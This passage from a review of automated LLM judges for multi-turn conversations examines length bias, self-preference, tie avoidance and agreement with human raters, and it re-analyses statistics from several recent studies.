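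Neither study tested successive turns of one conversation. Temkit's questions were unrelated, and the prior scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study were for supposed earlier versions of the same text. In a real conversation, an earlier verdict can be useful. If the judge noted on turn 2 that the assistant ignored the missing oven, a stricter score is justified when the assistant does it again on turn 4. Earlier scores may also help a judge use its scale consistently.

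A developer can keep most of this benefit without the risk by starting a new call for each turn and including the earlier messages but not the earlier scores. The judge can still see that the assistant has repeated a mistake, and the extra cost is small where the provider discounts repeated text. This isn't possible when a judge writes notes on all turns in one call, because it sees its earlier notes as it writes each new one. Scoring a few hundred turns both ways, in a running session and in fresh calls, would show how much earlier scores affect later ones for a particular judge and rubric.

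## Length, style and the judge's own model family

A judge that weighs every turn fairly can still favour the chatbot that writes more, or the one whose writing resembles its own. Both preferences are hard to measure because the longer reply may actually be better, and the judge's own model may have produced the better conversation.

### Long replies and many turns

A transcript can be long because the replies are long or because the conversation has many turns, and a judge could react to one and not the other. Suppose the assistant in the lunch example writes four replies of 50 words each. The total would double from 200 to 400 words if each reply were twice as long or if the user asked four more questions. With longer replies, the user may read twice as much text for the same four answers, while with more questions the user gets eight answers.

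The number of turns is harder to interpret than the length of replies. A conversation may continue because the user finds it useful, or because the assistant keeps misunderstanding the request. Many comparisons hold the number of turns constant by giving two assistants the same user messages, so most of the evidence on length bias concerns long replies.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the number of turns affects a score. Eight models each played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, and each side sent four messages per consultation. The researchers also cut every conversation to its first two, four and six messages. At each length, the same eight models acted as judges and ranked the eight conversations about each case. But no judge compared a short version with a longer one, so the study can't show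 whether more turns raise a score.

Conversations with more text tended to rank better than others with the same number of messages. Among conversations of two messages, doubling the text was associated with a rank 1.66 places better out of eight. With four, six or eight messages, the difference was between 2.70 and 3.00 places. These figures adjust for which model played the doctor and where the conversation appeared in the prompt. They don't adjust for quality, because no doctors had rated the conversations, and a doctor who writes more may also ask more of the right questions.

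A cleaner test would add complete but unimportant exchanges to a conversation about planning lunches, such as a question about how long cooked beans keep and a correct one-sentence answer. If the rubric covers only how well the assistant plans the lunches, the score should stay the same. A second version would add the same number of words to the existing replies without adding information. Comparing the two would separate the effect of extra turns from that of extra words.

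### How often people choose the longer reply

People often prefer longer replies too, so detecting a judge's length bias requires comparing how often it picks the longer reply with how often people do. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides this comparison for voice assistants in multi-turn conversations. People and three AI judges chose between pairs of spoken replies. The paper measures length in seconds and defines length bias as the share of choices that went to the longer reply minus the share that went to the shorter one.

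| Who chose | Longer reply | Shorter reply | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.3 |

Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer reply only 2.1 percentage points more often than people did. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (56.7% to 60.6% for the judge, 53.6% to 59.3% for people), and a gap of this size could easily be chance. Du and colleagues conclude that AI judges overvalue length by comparing this one judge's 17.3 with the human 12.9. Each figure is the share of choices that went to the longer reply minus the share that went to the shorter one, which doubles the apparent gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro differs more clearly from people, but it chose the longer reply less often than they did.

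Another weakness of the comparison is that it measures length by duration, so slow speech makes a reply count as longer. The system also paired assistants by their current ratings, so people and judges may not have compared the same replies. The study does justify some preference for length, since very short replies did badly, but extra time beyond a certain minimum brought little benefit.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, though with single replies instead of conversations. Twelve judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, assessed the same 2,205 pairs as human annotators, in seven languages. On average, the judges chose the longer reply in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer reply more often than people did.

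On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer reply about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. This could reflect a length bias or a difference of opinion about content, since a reply twice as long usually contains more. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that their data can't separate the two. The gap between judges and people also varied by criterion, from 1.4 points for relevance to 6.5 for naturalness. If a judge mistakes elaborate prose for natural prose, that would be a particular problem in rating conversation.

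### Padded replies and a correlation near zero

To separate the effects of length and content, *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested pairs in which the longer reply contained filler and pairs in which the shorter reply was cut off. Three judges, labelled Pro, Flash and Llama, preferred the padded replies, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where positive values favour length. Claude leaned towards the shorter reply (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter reply was cut off, all five judges chose the longer one in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o therefore responded to the content of the extra text, while the other three also rewarded filler.

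*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts a judge as biased if a manipulation changes more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. In its main test of verbosity, none of the five judges from 2026 was biased by this definition, but one of the two older judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) was. Newer judges may therefore be less affected by padding, though seven judges are too few to establish a trend.

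In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench. For each judge, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between answers A and B. The correlations ranged from 0.0004 for Minimax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers conclude that length has become a much smaller concern under standard pairwise prompts.

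These values are surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if longer answers tend to be better. If only the direction of the length difference counts, the two sides are balanced and there are no ties, a correlation of r means that the longer answer wins in a share

(1 + r) / 2

of comparisons. A correlation of 0.01 would then mean 50.5%, or practically no preference. Suppose instead that people choose the longer answer 60% of the time on MT-Bench, about as often as in *PRIMEAPE*. A judge that agrees with them on 83% of comparisons, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with length, would choose the longer answer in 0.6 × 0.83 + 0.4 × 0.17 = 57% of cases. That gives a correlation of about 0.13, more than ten times the highest value in the study. Using actual word counts would change the figure somewhat, but probably not by that much.

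People may have no preference for length on MT-Bench, but Norman and colleagues don't report a human figure. The calculation could also have removed the effect. The judges saw every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Suppose answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y and wins both times. In the first order the difference is +100 and the verdict is A, and in the second the difference is −100 and the verdict is B, which gives a positive correlation. If the calculation kept +100 for both orders, the two verdicts would cancel out, and even a judge with a strong preference for length would score near zero. Norman and colleagues don't explain how they combined the orders, so this is only a possibility.

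The experiment also used a single prompt and switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. Norman and colleagues caution against generalising from it. Judges could still have a length bias elsewhere despite a near-zero correlation on this benchmark. The correlation is also weaker evidence against a length bias than a test with padded replies, because it doesn't hold quality constant.

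### Group chats on which judges and people disagree

*Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, the study with the shuffled messages, reports the largest gap between judges and people. Its conversations are casual chats among three invented characters about topics such as hobbies or an imaginary heist, with no user asking for help. One model plays all three characters, and its instructions limit each message to about 20 words. Short messages suit this kind of chat, so the study is a severe test of whether judges reward length for its own sake.

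Six models produced conversations on ten topics. Eight people and three automated judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) compared pairs of these conversations. The prompt for the automated judges included instructions to ignore length and to consider a tie if the two conversations were close in quality.

| Who agrees with whom on overall preference | κ |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.29 |
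| Gemini 3 Flash with people | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 with people | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with people | 0.11 |
| Judges with each other (average) | 0.68 |

The study reports 319 comparisons in some places and 150 in others. Six models make 15 pairings, or 150 across ten topics, so 319 is probably the number of human votes.

People agreed only modestly about which chat was better, which limits how well any judge could match them. However, the judges agreed with people only about half as well as people agreed with each other. The judges agreed with each other much better than they agreed with people, so they evidently share preferences that the people did not have. The win rates show some of these preferences.

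| Model that wrote the chat | Tokens per message | People | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.4 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23.0 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.9 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 17.9 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

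The human column isn't directly comparable with the others because a tie counts as a win for neither side, so the human win rates average 39%, while the judges' average 50%. If ties counted as half a win, GPT-5.1 would reach about 55% with human raters, still far below the 86% to 100% it got from the judges.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to length. Message length accounts for 94% of the variation in win rates with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 51% with Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5.2, the published figures give 74%. But these percentages are based on six models, and one of them, GPT-5.1, wrote much longer messages than the rest. Without GPT-5.1, length still accounts for 97% of the variation for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 26% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Gemini 3 Flash. The Llama judge ranked the six models exactly in order of message length. The other two judges strongly preferred GPT-5.1,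 and their second choice was Gemini 3 Pro, whose messages were shorter than average.

People also favored longer messages, up to a point. The same calculation gives 40% for their win rates, and 83% without GPT-5.1. Their preference rises from 18% for the shortest messages to between 44% and 46% for messages of 22 to 24 tokens, then levels off, so GPT-5.1 gained nothing with people from its much longer messages. *MTalk-Bench* similarly found that replies need a minimum length, beyond which more adds little. On this evidence, the judges err by continuing to reward a model after people have stopped, though length is clearly the reason only for Llama 3.3 70B.

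### Ties that judges never declare

People declared a tie in 21% of their choices. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash never did, and Llama 3.3 70B did once, although the prompt offered that option. A judge that never declares a tie disagrees with people whenever they declare one, so part of the low agreement is unrelated to length or style.

The size of that part can be estimated. If people tie in 21% of cases, a judge that never ties can match them in at most 79%. Suppose the judge and the people otherwise divide their choices evenly between the two sides. Chance agreement is then 0.395, and the highest κ that the judge could reach is

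κ = (0.79 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395) = 0.65

The judges' values of 0.11 to 0.18 are far below this ceiling, so ties alone can't explain the disagreement, though they do make it look worse. The judges gave the same verdict as people in 46% to 49% of cases, which the study describes as no better than a coin toss. Leaving out the cases where people declared a tie raises agreement to between 58% and 62%, which is still weak but better than guessing.

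The researchers' counting method may also have reduced the number of ties. They ran each pair in both orders and recorded a win if the judge was consistent, or if a majority of three runs favoured one side. If none of the three runs ended in a tie, one side always had a majority, so they could record a win even when the judge changed its pick with the order. The MT-Bench researchers counted such a reversal as a tie.

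Other judges are also reluctant to declare ties. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators declared ties in 13.8% of comparisons on overall quality and in 94.6% on safety, and judges predicted far fewer. When the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator, 57% of the time they had picked a winner where the annotator saw none. If a judge rarely declares ties between two versions of a chatbot, a small preference for one style can decide every close case the same way and turn a negligible difference into a long series of wins.

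### One GPT-5.1 speaker among Llama speakers

The researchers mixed models within a chat to test whether the judges were responding to GPT-5.1's writing or to better conversations. In each mixed chat, GPT-5.1 played one character and Llama 3.3 70B played the other two. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 compared these chats with all-Llama and all-GPT versions on the same ten topics. The researchers expected mixing styles to make a conversation less consistent, so a judge that valued consistency should have marked the mixed chats down.

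On all ten topics, both judges preferred the all-GPT chat to the mixed chat and the mixed chat to the all-Llama chat. People showed no clear preference. When they compared mixed chats with all-Llama chats, 37.5% of votes went to the mixed chats and 33.3% to the all-Llama chats, and the rest were ties. When they compared mixed chats with all-GPT chats, each got 38.1%. These percentages are consistent with totals of only 24 and 21 votes, which are too few to rule out a moderate preference, though one as one-sided as the judges' is very unlikely.

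The judges' ranking followed the share of GPT-5.1's messages much more closely than people's did, but the result doesn't show which property of those messages the judges favored. GPT-5.1 wrote about ten tokens more per message than Llama 3.3 70B, so chats with one GPT-5.1 speaker were longer, and chats with three were longer still. Vocabulary, tone and the number of ideas per message probably changed as well. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate length from the other features of an assistant's style. An obvious next step would be to repeat the comparison with GPT-5.1's messages shortened to the length of Llama's.

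The shuffled-message test supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw from it. They put the messages of GPT-5.1's chats in random order, so that answers could come before questions, and had judges compare them with intact chats by Qwen 3 30B. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 preferred the shuffled chats 10 to 0. The researchers infer that judges rely mainly on a model's style and don't reliably penalise broken structure.

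But Qwen 3 30B had the lowest win rate of the six models with people and with two of the three judges, and the third judge, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked only GPT-OSS 120B lower. Before the shuffling, GPT-5.2 had also preferred GPT-5.1's chats in every comparison. The judges may have penalized the shuffled chats, but not enough to prefer Qwen's. The test therefore shows only that any penalty for shuffling was smaller than the gap the judges found between the two models. To measure that penalty, the researchers would have to compare each shuffled chat with its own ordered version. They also collected no human votes on the shuffled chats, so it is unclear how many people would have chosen Qwen's.

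Even with these limits, the result should worry anyone who uses such a judge to compare chatbots with different styles. If the judge's preference for one model's writing can outweigh the conversation being in random order, it could also outweigh a single contradiction or a forgotten instruction.

### When a model judges its own family

GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5.1 a perfect record in the group chats, but the other two judges, from different companies, also scored it highly, at 96% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was therefore only 9 points above their average. Gemini 3 Flash gave Gemini 3 Pro 84%, which is 29 points above the average of the other two judges. By this comparison, the Gemini judge favoured its own model family more, though GPT-5.2 could not have scored GPT-5.1 any higher.

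Comparing a judge with other judges matters because a raw score reflects the judge's strictness, the quality of the text and any preference the judge has for its own model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own text and for other models' text ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

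*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific requests, describes a correction that removes strictness and quality by subtraction:

self-preference = (own score − score for others, from the judge) − (the same difference, from the other judges)

One of its three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the only one to rank itself first. It did so because it gave its rival, Claude Opus 5, an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave 8.15 and 8.29. Self-preference can therefore appear as overly low scores for a competitor, which a developer would miss by checking only whether a judge's scores for its own model look too high.

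Ansari and colleagues apply the same idea to ranks. They take the average rank that the other seven judges give a model's text and subtract the rank that the model's own judge gives it. By this measure, all eight judges ranked their own model's answers to single medical questions too favourably, on average by 1.22 places out of eight. The figure was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. However, the other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so 0.97 is close to the maximum possible for it.

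In the simulated consultations, the average self-preference was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. It didn't change significantly with the number of messages (p = 0.17), so there is no sign that it builds up over the first eight messages. The judges favoured their own model's text even though the prompts didn't name the models, and naming them in a further test on single questions made the effect slightly weaker. The judges may be responding to familiar style, or to ideas about good medicine that a model applies both when it writes and when it judges. In the second case, the judge could be right and the other seven wrong, which only ratings by doctors could settle. A similar overlap probably explains why GPT-5.5 ranked lower in *RankJudge* once another model wrote the conversations.

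*PRIMEAPE* compares judges with human annotators and with other judges. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's replies by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. But being in the same family doesn't reliably predict the effect. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own replies by 10.0 points but marked GPT-4's down by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

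*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the main contrary evidence. Its benchmark has 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns, in which the last reply depends on details from much earlier. In one, the user mentions a cat and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers for the home, so the assistant must avoid lilies, which are poisonous to cats. For most of the tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro mark the final reply against a list of yes-or-no items. Each judge sees the full conversation and one item at a time.

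Ye and colleagues found that judges favored their own model family by only 0.4 percentage points (p = 0.24) after controlling for each judge's strictness and the ability of the 22 systems under test. The published scores for GPT-5.5 illustrate the calculation. GPT-5.2 gave it 75.0% and Qwen 3.6 gave it 80.3%, but Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores in general. GPT-5.5 scored 16.0 points above the judge's average for all systems when GPT-5.2 was the judge, 16.5 with Qwen 3.6 and 16.2 with DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

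The study had three judges and only six systems from their families, so it could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as those in *PRIMEAPE*. The results may differ because this study's judges answered questions that left little room for taste, such as whether a reply recommends lilies, and that had correct answers fixed by the researchers in advance. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also used a fixed rubric and found neither a benefit from long answers nor a clear self-preference. Its GPT-5.6 Luna judges scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher than Luna's own (0.886 against 0.874).

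Having a rubric is not enough to produce this effect. Ansari and colleagues gave their judges five broad criteria, such as completeness and clinical usefulness, and self-preference was about the same with them (1.22 places) as without them (1.26). In *PRIMEAPE*, self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness, the criteria that leave the most room for a judge's own preferences. Ratings of whole conversations usually rely on this kind of overall impression, so the *Hy-MultiTurn* result is reassuring for checklists applied to one reply, but much less so for a judge that scores a full transcript from 1 to 5.

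## How closely judges agree with human raters

Published agreement between automated judges and human raters on multi-turn conversations ranges from about 0.2 to 0.9. Differences between judge models can't account for all of this range, because a single judge, Gemma 4 31B, has produced values from 0.51 to 0.90. The studies also differ in what the raters decided, which conversations they read and which statistic the researchers calculated.

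Two of the recent studies test assistants that carry out tasks. In *ToolTurns*, an assistant uses web services to answer three related requests from a simulated user. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) has coding assistants question a simulated user to learn about real software problems and then fix them. Two others concern sensitive conversations. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who defend questionable conduct and grow more confrontational. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants notice a harmful intention that becomes clear only over three turns about a photograph.

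*MultiTalk* (2026) placed speech models in recordings of real group conversations, such as meetings, that averaged 33 minutes. Each model played one participant, and the judge read its replies in a transcript. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) collected UPHELD, a dataset of human ratings of single messages within conversations.

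The table adds the TD-EVAL study of booking and shopping assistants for comparison. Unless the table states otherwise, κ is Cohen's κ.

| Study | Judge | What the raters scored | Sample | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ToolTurns* | gpt-oss | Each request: resolved or not | – | κ 0.68 | – |
| *ToolTurns* | gpt-oss | Whole conversation: quality | – | Weighted κ 0.53 | – |
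| King and Flanigan | Gemma 4 31B | Whole conversation: naturalness | 360 | Weighted κ 0.70 | – |
| King and Flanigan | Gemma 4 31B | Whole conversation: coherence | 360 | Weighted κ 0.51 | – |
| *MultiTalk* | Gemma 4 31B | One participant's part in a conversation | 100 | Spearman 0.90 | – |
| *MultiTalk* | Qwen3.5-27B | The same | 100 | Spearman 0.85 | – |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whole conversation: four criteria | 70 | Spearman 0.34 to 0.65 | ICC 0.68 to 0.72 |
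| TD-EVAL | GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 90 | Randolph's κ 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Subasic and colleagues | Not named | Next message: same content as a human-written one | 4,777 messages | Correlation 0.23 to 0.40 | κ 0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | Whole conversation: safety and helpfulness | 50 | Averages differ by 0.01 to 0.04 points | – |

Four of these papers report how well their judges agree with human raters without reporting, in the same passage, how well the raters agree with each other. A κ of 0.70 could therefore be close to the best achievable on those conversations, or well short of it. None of the figures measures recall, the share of actual failures that a judge catches, and poor recall was the main weakness of the system that checked the ordering assistant.

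For mental-health conversations, the clearest result is still the DistressBench judge's agreement with clinicians on final replies (κ = 0.81). This was higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other in one set of conversations (κ = 0.64).

### Faults that a rater can point to

*ToolTurns* uses gpt-oss to judge both individual requests and whole conversations. For each request, the judge reads the user's question, the assistant's tool calls and their results, and decides whether the assistant fully met the request. The prompt contains the evidence for this decision, and κ with human raters was 0.68. The judge also rates the whole conversation on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, each on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Agreement on these ratings was lower, with a quadratic-weighted κ of 0.53, even though this weighting gives partial credit for near misses.

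King and Flanigan's results don't fit the rule that these findings might suggest, that judges agree with people about facts and disagree with them about taste. Agreement was higher on naturalness, which depends on how easy an assistant is to talk to (κ = 0.70), than on coherence, which depends on whether the assistant's messages lead logically to a solution (κ = 0.51).

The faults that lowered naturalness were easy to see. GPT-5 often repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user or failed to end the conversation properly. Devstral 2 Small, a smaller coding model, never answered the user in 23% to 34% of conversations. Rating coherence requires following the whole exchange and deciding whether the assistant asked for the details it needed. Such comparisons across turns are hard for automated judges.

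The coherence scale may also hide some disagreement. An assistant gets a 3 if each message follows from the previous ones and the messages together lead towards a solution, a 2 if it meets only one of these conditions, and a 1 if it meets neither. A judge and a person can both give a 2 but disagree about which condition was met, and this counts as full agreement when κ is calculated.

Deng and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's scores for empathy had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with people's, but its scores for ethical guidance reached only 0.34. A judge can see an expression of sympathy in the reply. To rate ethical guidance, it has to recognise what is wrong with the user's conduct, including risks that the user only implies, and decide whether the assistant dealt with it properly. Agreement seems to depend more on whether a rater can point to the evidence than on whether the question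 is one of fact or taste.

A high realism score from a judge doesn't guarantee that the text resembles what people write. *ToolTurns* used GPT-4o-mini to rate how realistic the user's side of a conversation was. Simulated users averaged about 0.76 out of 1, while users in human-written conversations averaged 0.58, or 0.61 without the shortest conversations. The human-written conversations came from an older benchmark, were often brief and stilted, and involved a different assistant, so the gap doesn't prove that the judge prefers simulated users.

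### How well another person would have done

Deng and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between conversations. The ICC for the average of the three annotators' ratings ranged from 0.675 to 0.720. An average is more reliable than a single rating, so these values can't be compared directly with the correlations for GPT-4o, which is a single rater.

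A fairer comparison is with an imaginary fourth annotator who is as reliable as the other three. If R is the reliability of an average of three ratings, the reliability of one rating is

r = R / (3 − 2R)

and the fourth annotator's expected correlation with the average of the others is

√(r · R)

For ethical guidance, R is 0.688. That gives r = 0.688 / 1.624 = 0.42 and an expected correlation of √(0.42 × 0.688) = 0.54.

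| Criterion | Reliability of the three-person average | Expected for a fourth annotator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful tone | 0.675 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.688 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Empathy | 0.720 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.716 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

On this estimate, GPT-4o rated tone and empathy about as well as another person would have, but did clearly worse on ethical guidance and specificity. The estimate is rough because it combines two kinds of correlation, and because each of GPT-4o's lower values, based on 70 conversations, is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. The two shortfalls are near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce.

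The paper explains the weak result for ethical guidance partly by saying that people agree less about ethics. Its own figures don't support this, since the annotators agreed slightly more about ethical guidance (0.688) than about tone (0.675), and GPT-4o did much better on tone. Reply length may partly explain the weak result for specificity. Deng and colleagues note that GPT-4o gave two chatbots high scores because their long, repetitive replies appeared detailed.

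UPHELD shows the effect of human disagreement more directly, because five people rated every message. When all five gave the same score, the judge's agreement with them on a five-point scale was 0.63. It fell to 0.38 when only three or four gave the same score, and to 0.34 when only two did. For yes-or-no verdicts, the corresponding figures were 0.93, 0.80 and 0.76.

Part of this rise comes from the choice of messages. The researchers added random messages and close paraphrases of the human-written ones as controls, and people agreed most about these. The unanimous group therefore probably contains many messages that almost any rater could score correctly.

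The gap between the judge's agreement and the human figure also widened as more people agreed on a case. On the five-point scale, the judge's agreement was 0.13 lower where only two people agreed (0.34 against 0.47) and 0.37 lower where all five did (0.63 against 1.00). This fits the finding in *Beyond correlation* that judges appear most similar to human raters where people are divided.

### Sharing the judge's rubric

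Raters who use the judge's own rubric should agree with it more often, because both are then scoring the same thing. Deng and colleagues gave their annotators the same prompts and scoring guide as GPT-4o, and the clinicians in DistressBench also followed their judge's rule. High agreement under these conditions shows that the judge applies the rubric as people do, but not that users, who have never seen the rubric, would rate the conversations the same way.

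A shared rubric doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Deng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.47 when they combined their four criteria. When Subasic and colleagues gave the judge the instructions they had written for people, its correlation with human ratings of content fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.36. Instructions that work for people may need rewriting before a model can follow them well.

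The kind of agreement a developer needs depends on how they will use the scores. A developer checking whether a judge enforces a rule, such as never recommending an oven recipe for a kitchen without an oven, should show the raters that rule. Raters should rate conversations without the rubric if the goal is to predict whether users will like a chatbot.

### Single conversations and system averages

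King and Flanigan's judge ranked systems better than its agreement on single conversations might suggest. The researchers combined four models with three agent designs and had people rate 30 conversations from each of the 12 resulting systems. The judge ordered pairs of systems the same way people did in 100% of cases for naturalness and 84.3% for coherence.

These percentages cover only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, of which 42 met this condition for naturalness and 51 for coherence. People couldn't separate the rest, so the test leaves out the hardest comparisons. For coherence, the judge agreed with the human raters on 84.3% of the 51 pairs, which means it ranked 8 pairs in the wrong order. Random errors should rarely cause that when each average covers 30 scores, so the judge probably scored some systems too high or others too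 low.

Deng and colleagues also found that a ranking can be more stable than the scores behind it. Gemini 2.5, used as a second judge, ranked their five chatbots in the same order as GPT-4o. But it gave the weakest, Cosmo-3B, an average of 2.9 out of 10 for whole conversations, while GPT-4o gave it 4.3.

The highest correlations in the table, from *MultiTalk*, are also partly due to differences between systems. *MultiTalk* took 20 samples from each of five speech models and calculated one correlation over all 100. The models' average scores in the full benchmark ranged from 2.5 to 13.2 out of 100, and two of them scored below 0.4 in Chinese, which means they produced almost nothing useful.

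Large differences of this kind make high correlations easy to reach. Suppose half the samples in a test are hopeless and the other half are usable. A judge that separates the two halves correctly but orders the samples within each half at random will reach a Spearman correlation of 0.75 on average. Gemma 4 31B's 0.90 is well above that, so its scores probably reflect finer differences too. But the figure doesn't show how well it would separate good conversations from slightly better ones. To measure that, the researchers would have to calculate the correlation within each system.

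Comparing average scores is an even weaker test of agreement, because it doesn't show whether the judge and human raters agree on any single case. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate conversations from 1 to 5, for safety awareness when the user had a harmful purpose and for helpfulness when the user didn't. To validate the judge, they sampled 50 cases and compared its average scores for GPT-4.1 with human raters' averages.

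| Type of conversation | Score | GPT-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose emerges gradually | Safety awareness | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Harmful purpose stated at the start | Safety awareness | 3.01 | 3.00 |
| Harmless version of the first type | Helpfulness | 3.55 | 3.58 |
| Harmless version of the second type | Helpfulness | 3.95 | 3.92 |

The paper concludes that the judge is well aligned with human judgment, but averages can't establish that. If people rate four conversations 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a judge rates them 5, 4, 2 and 1, both averages are 3 and the correlation is −1. Such an extreme case is unlikely here. Four gaps this small would also be unlikely if the judge often disagreed with people at random, so the table is some evidence of real agreement. The correlation or κ over the same cases would have measured that agreement directly.

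It is also unclear how many ratings went into the averages. The judge gives whole numbers, so with 50 or fewer ratings the smallest possible average above 3 is 3.02. The table reports an average of 3.01, so it must include repeated or additional ratings that the description of the sample doesn't mention.

Liu and colleagues also had the judge score the same replies three times, and its average scores varied little (standard deviations below 0.07). This stability is useful when comparing two systems, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, because a judge can make the same mistakes every time.

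### UPHELD: five people for every message

Subasic and colleagues work at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where they hired professional script writers to write both sides of conversations about everyday tasks. In one, a chef guides a beginner through a recipe, and in another, a customer tries to cancel a subscription. The conversations average about 11 messages, which the paper calls turns. Other freelancers checked each conversation for coherence and natural style.

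The researchers then cut the conversations off at different points, withheld the writer's next message and had a language model write one instead. They used nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and the two kinds of control message. Five annotators read the conversation so far, the writer's message and the new one, without knowing who or what had written either. They answered three questions:

- Do the two messages have the same content (from 1 to 5)?
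- Do they have the same style (three steps)?
- Is the new message a reasonable way to continue (yes or no)?

The paper reports 30,715 sets of five ratings. The ratings cover only the next message in its context, so they can't show how well a judge scores whole conversations. The first two questions also measure how closely a message resembles what one writer wrote, but a good reply can be quite different.

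One printed example is from a conversation with a car buyer. The writer's message recommends a popular pickup truck and asks whether the customer has tried one. The model's message asks what the customer will use the truck for, how many passengers it must seat and how much they want to spend. One annotator gave the model's message the lowest score on all three rating questions, though many car buyers would find it useful to be asked these things.

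The researchers argue that everyday tasks leave little room for different good replies. To test this, they had GPT-4o continue the same conversation twice and then judge whether the two messages had similar content. GPT-4o judged them similar in 93% of cases from UPHELD, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But the test only compares GPT-4o's replies with each other, and two people or two different models might well reply differently.

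The researchers tested 12 automatic metrics against the human ratings. Four were prompts for a judge. The others compared the two messages by their shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers then trained three models to predict the human rating from all 12 metrics. The models included a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM).

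| Predictor | Correlation with people: content | Correlation with people: style |
|---|---|---|
| Four judge prompts | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Shared words (ROUGE, four versions) | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.32 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Linear regression on all metrics | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| SVM on all metrics | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Random forest on all metrics | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The judges did no better than simple comparisons of wording and worse than the embeddings. The paper takes this as evidence that judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations, but the printed prompts put that in doubt. None includes a question about style, although the researchers compared the resulting scores with people's ratings of style. One is about whether "the continuation seems natural and human generated", but it uses "continuation" as the label for the script writer's message, not the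 model's. The result for that prompt (0.23 for content) therefore shows little about judges.

The judges and annotators also follow different rules. Annotators had to give a content score of at most 3 to a message that was wordier than the writer's, even if it contained all the same information. The judge prompts don't include this rule. Neither the prompts nor the description of the judge metrics names the judge model, so readers can't tell whether a stronger one would do better.

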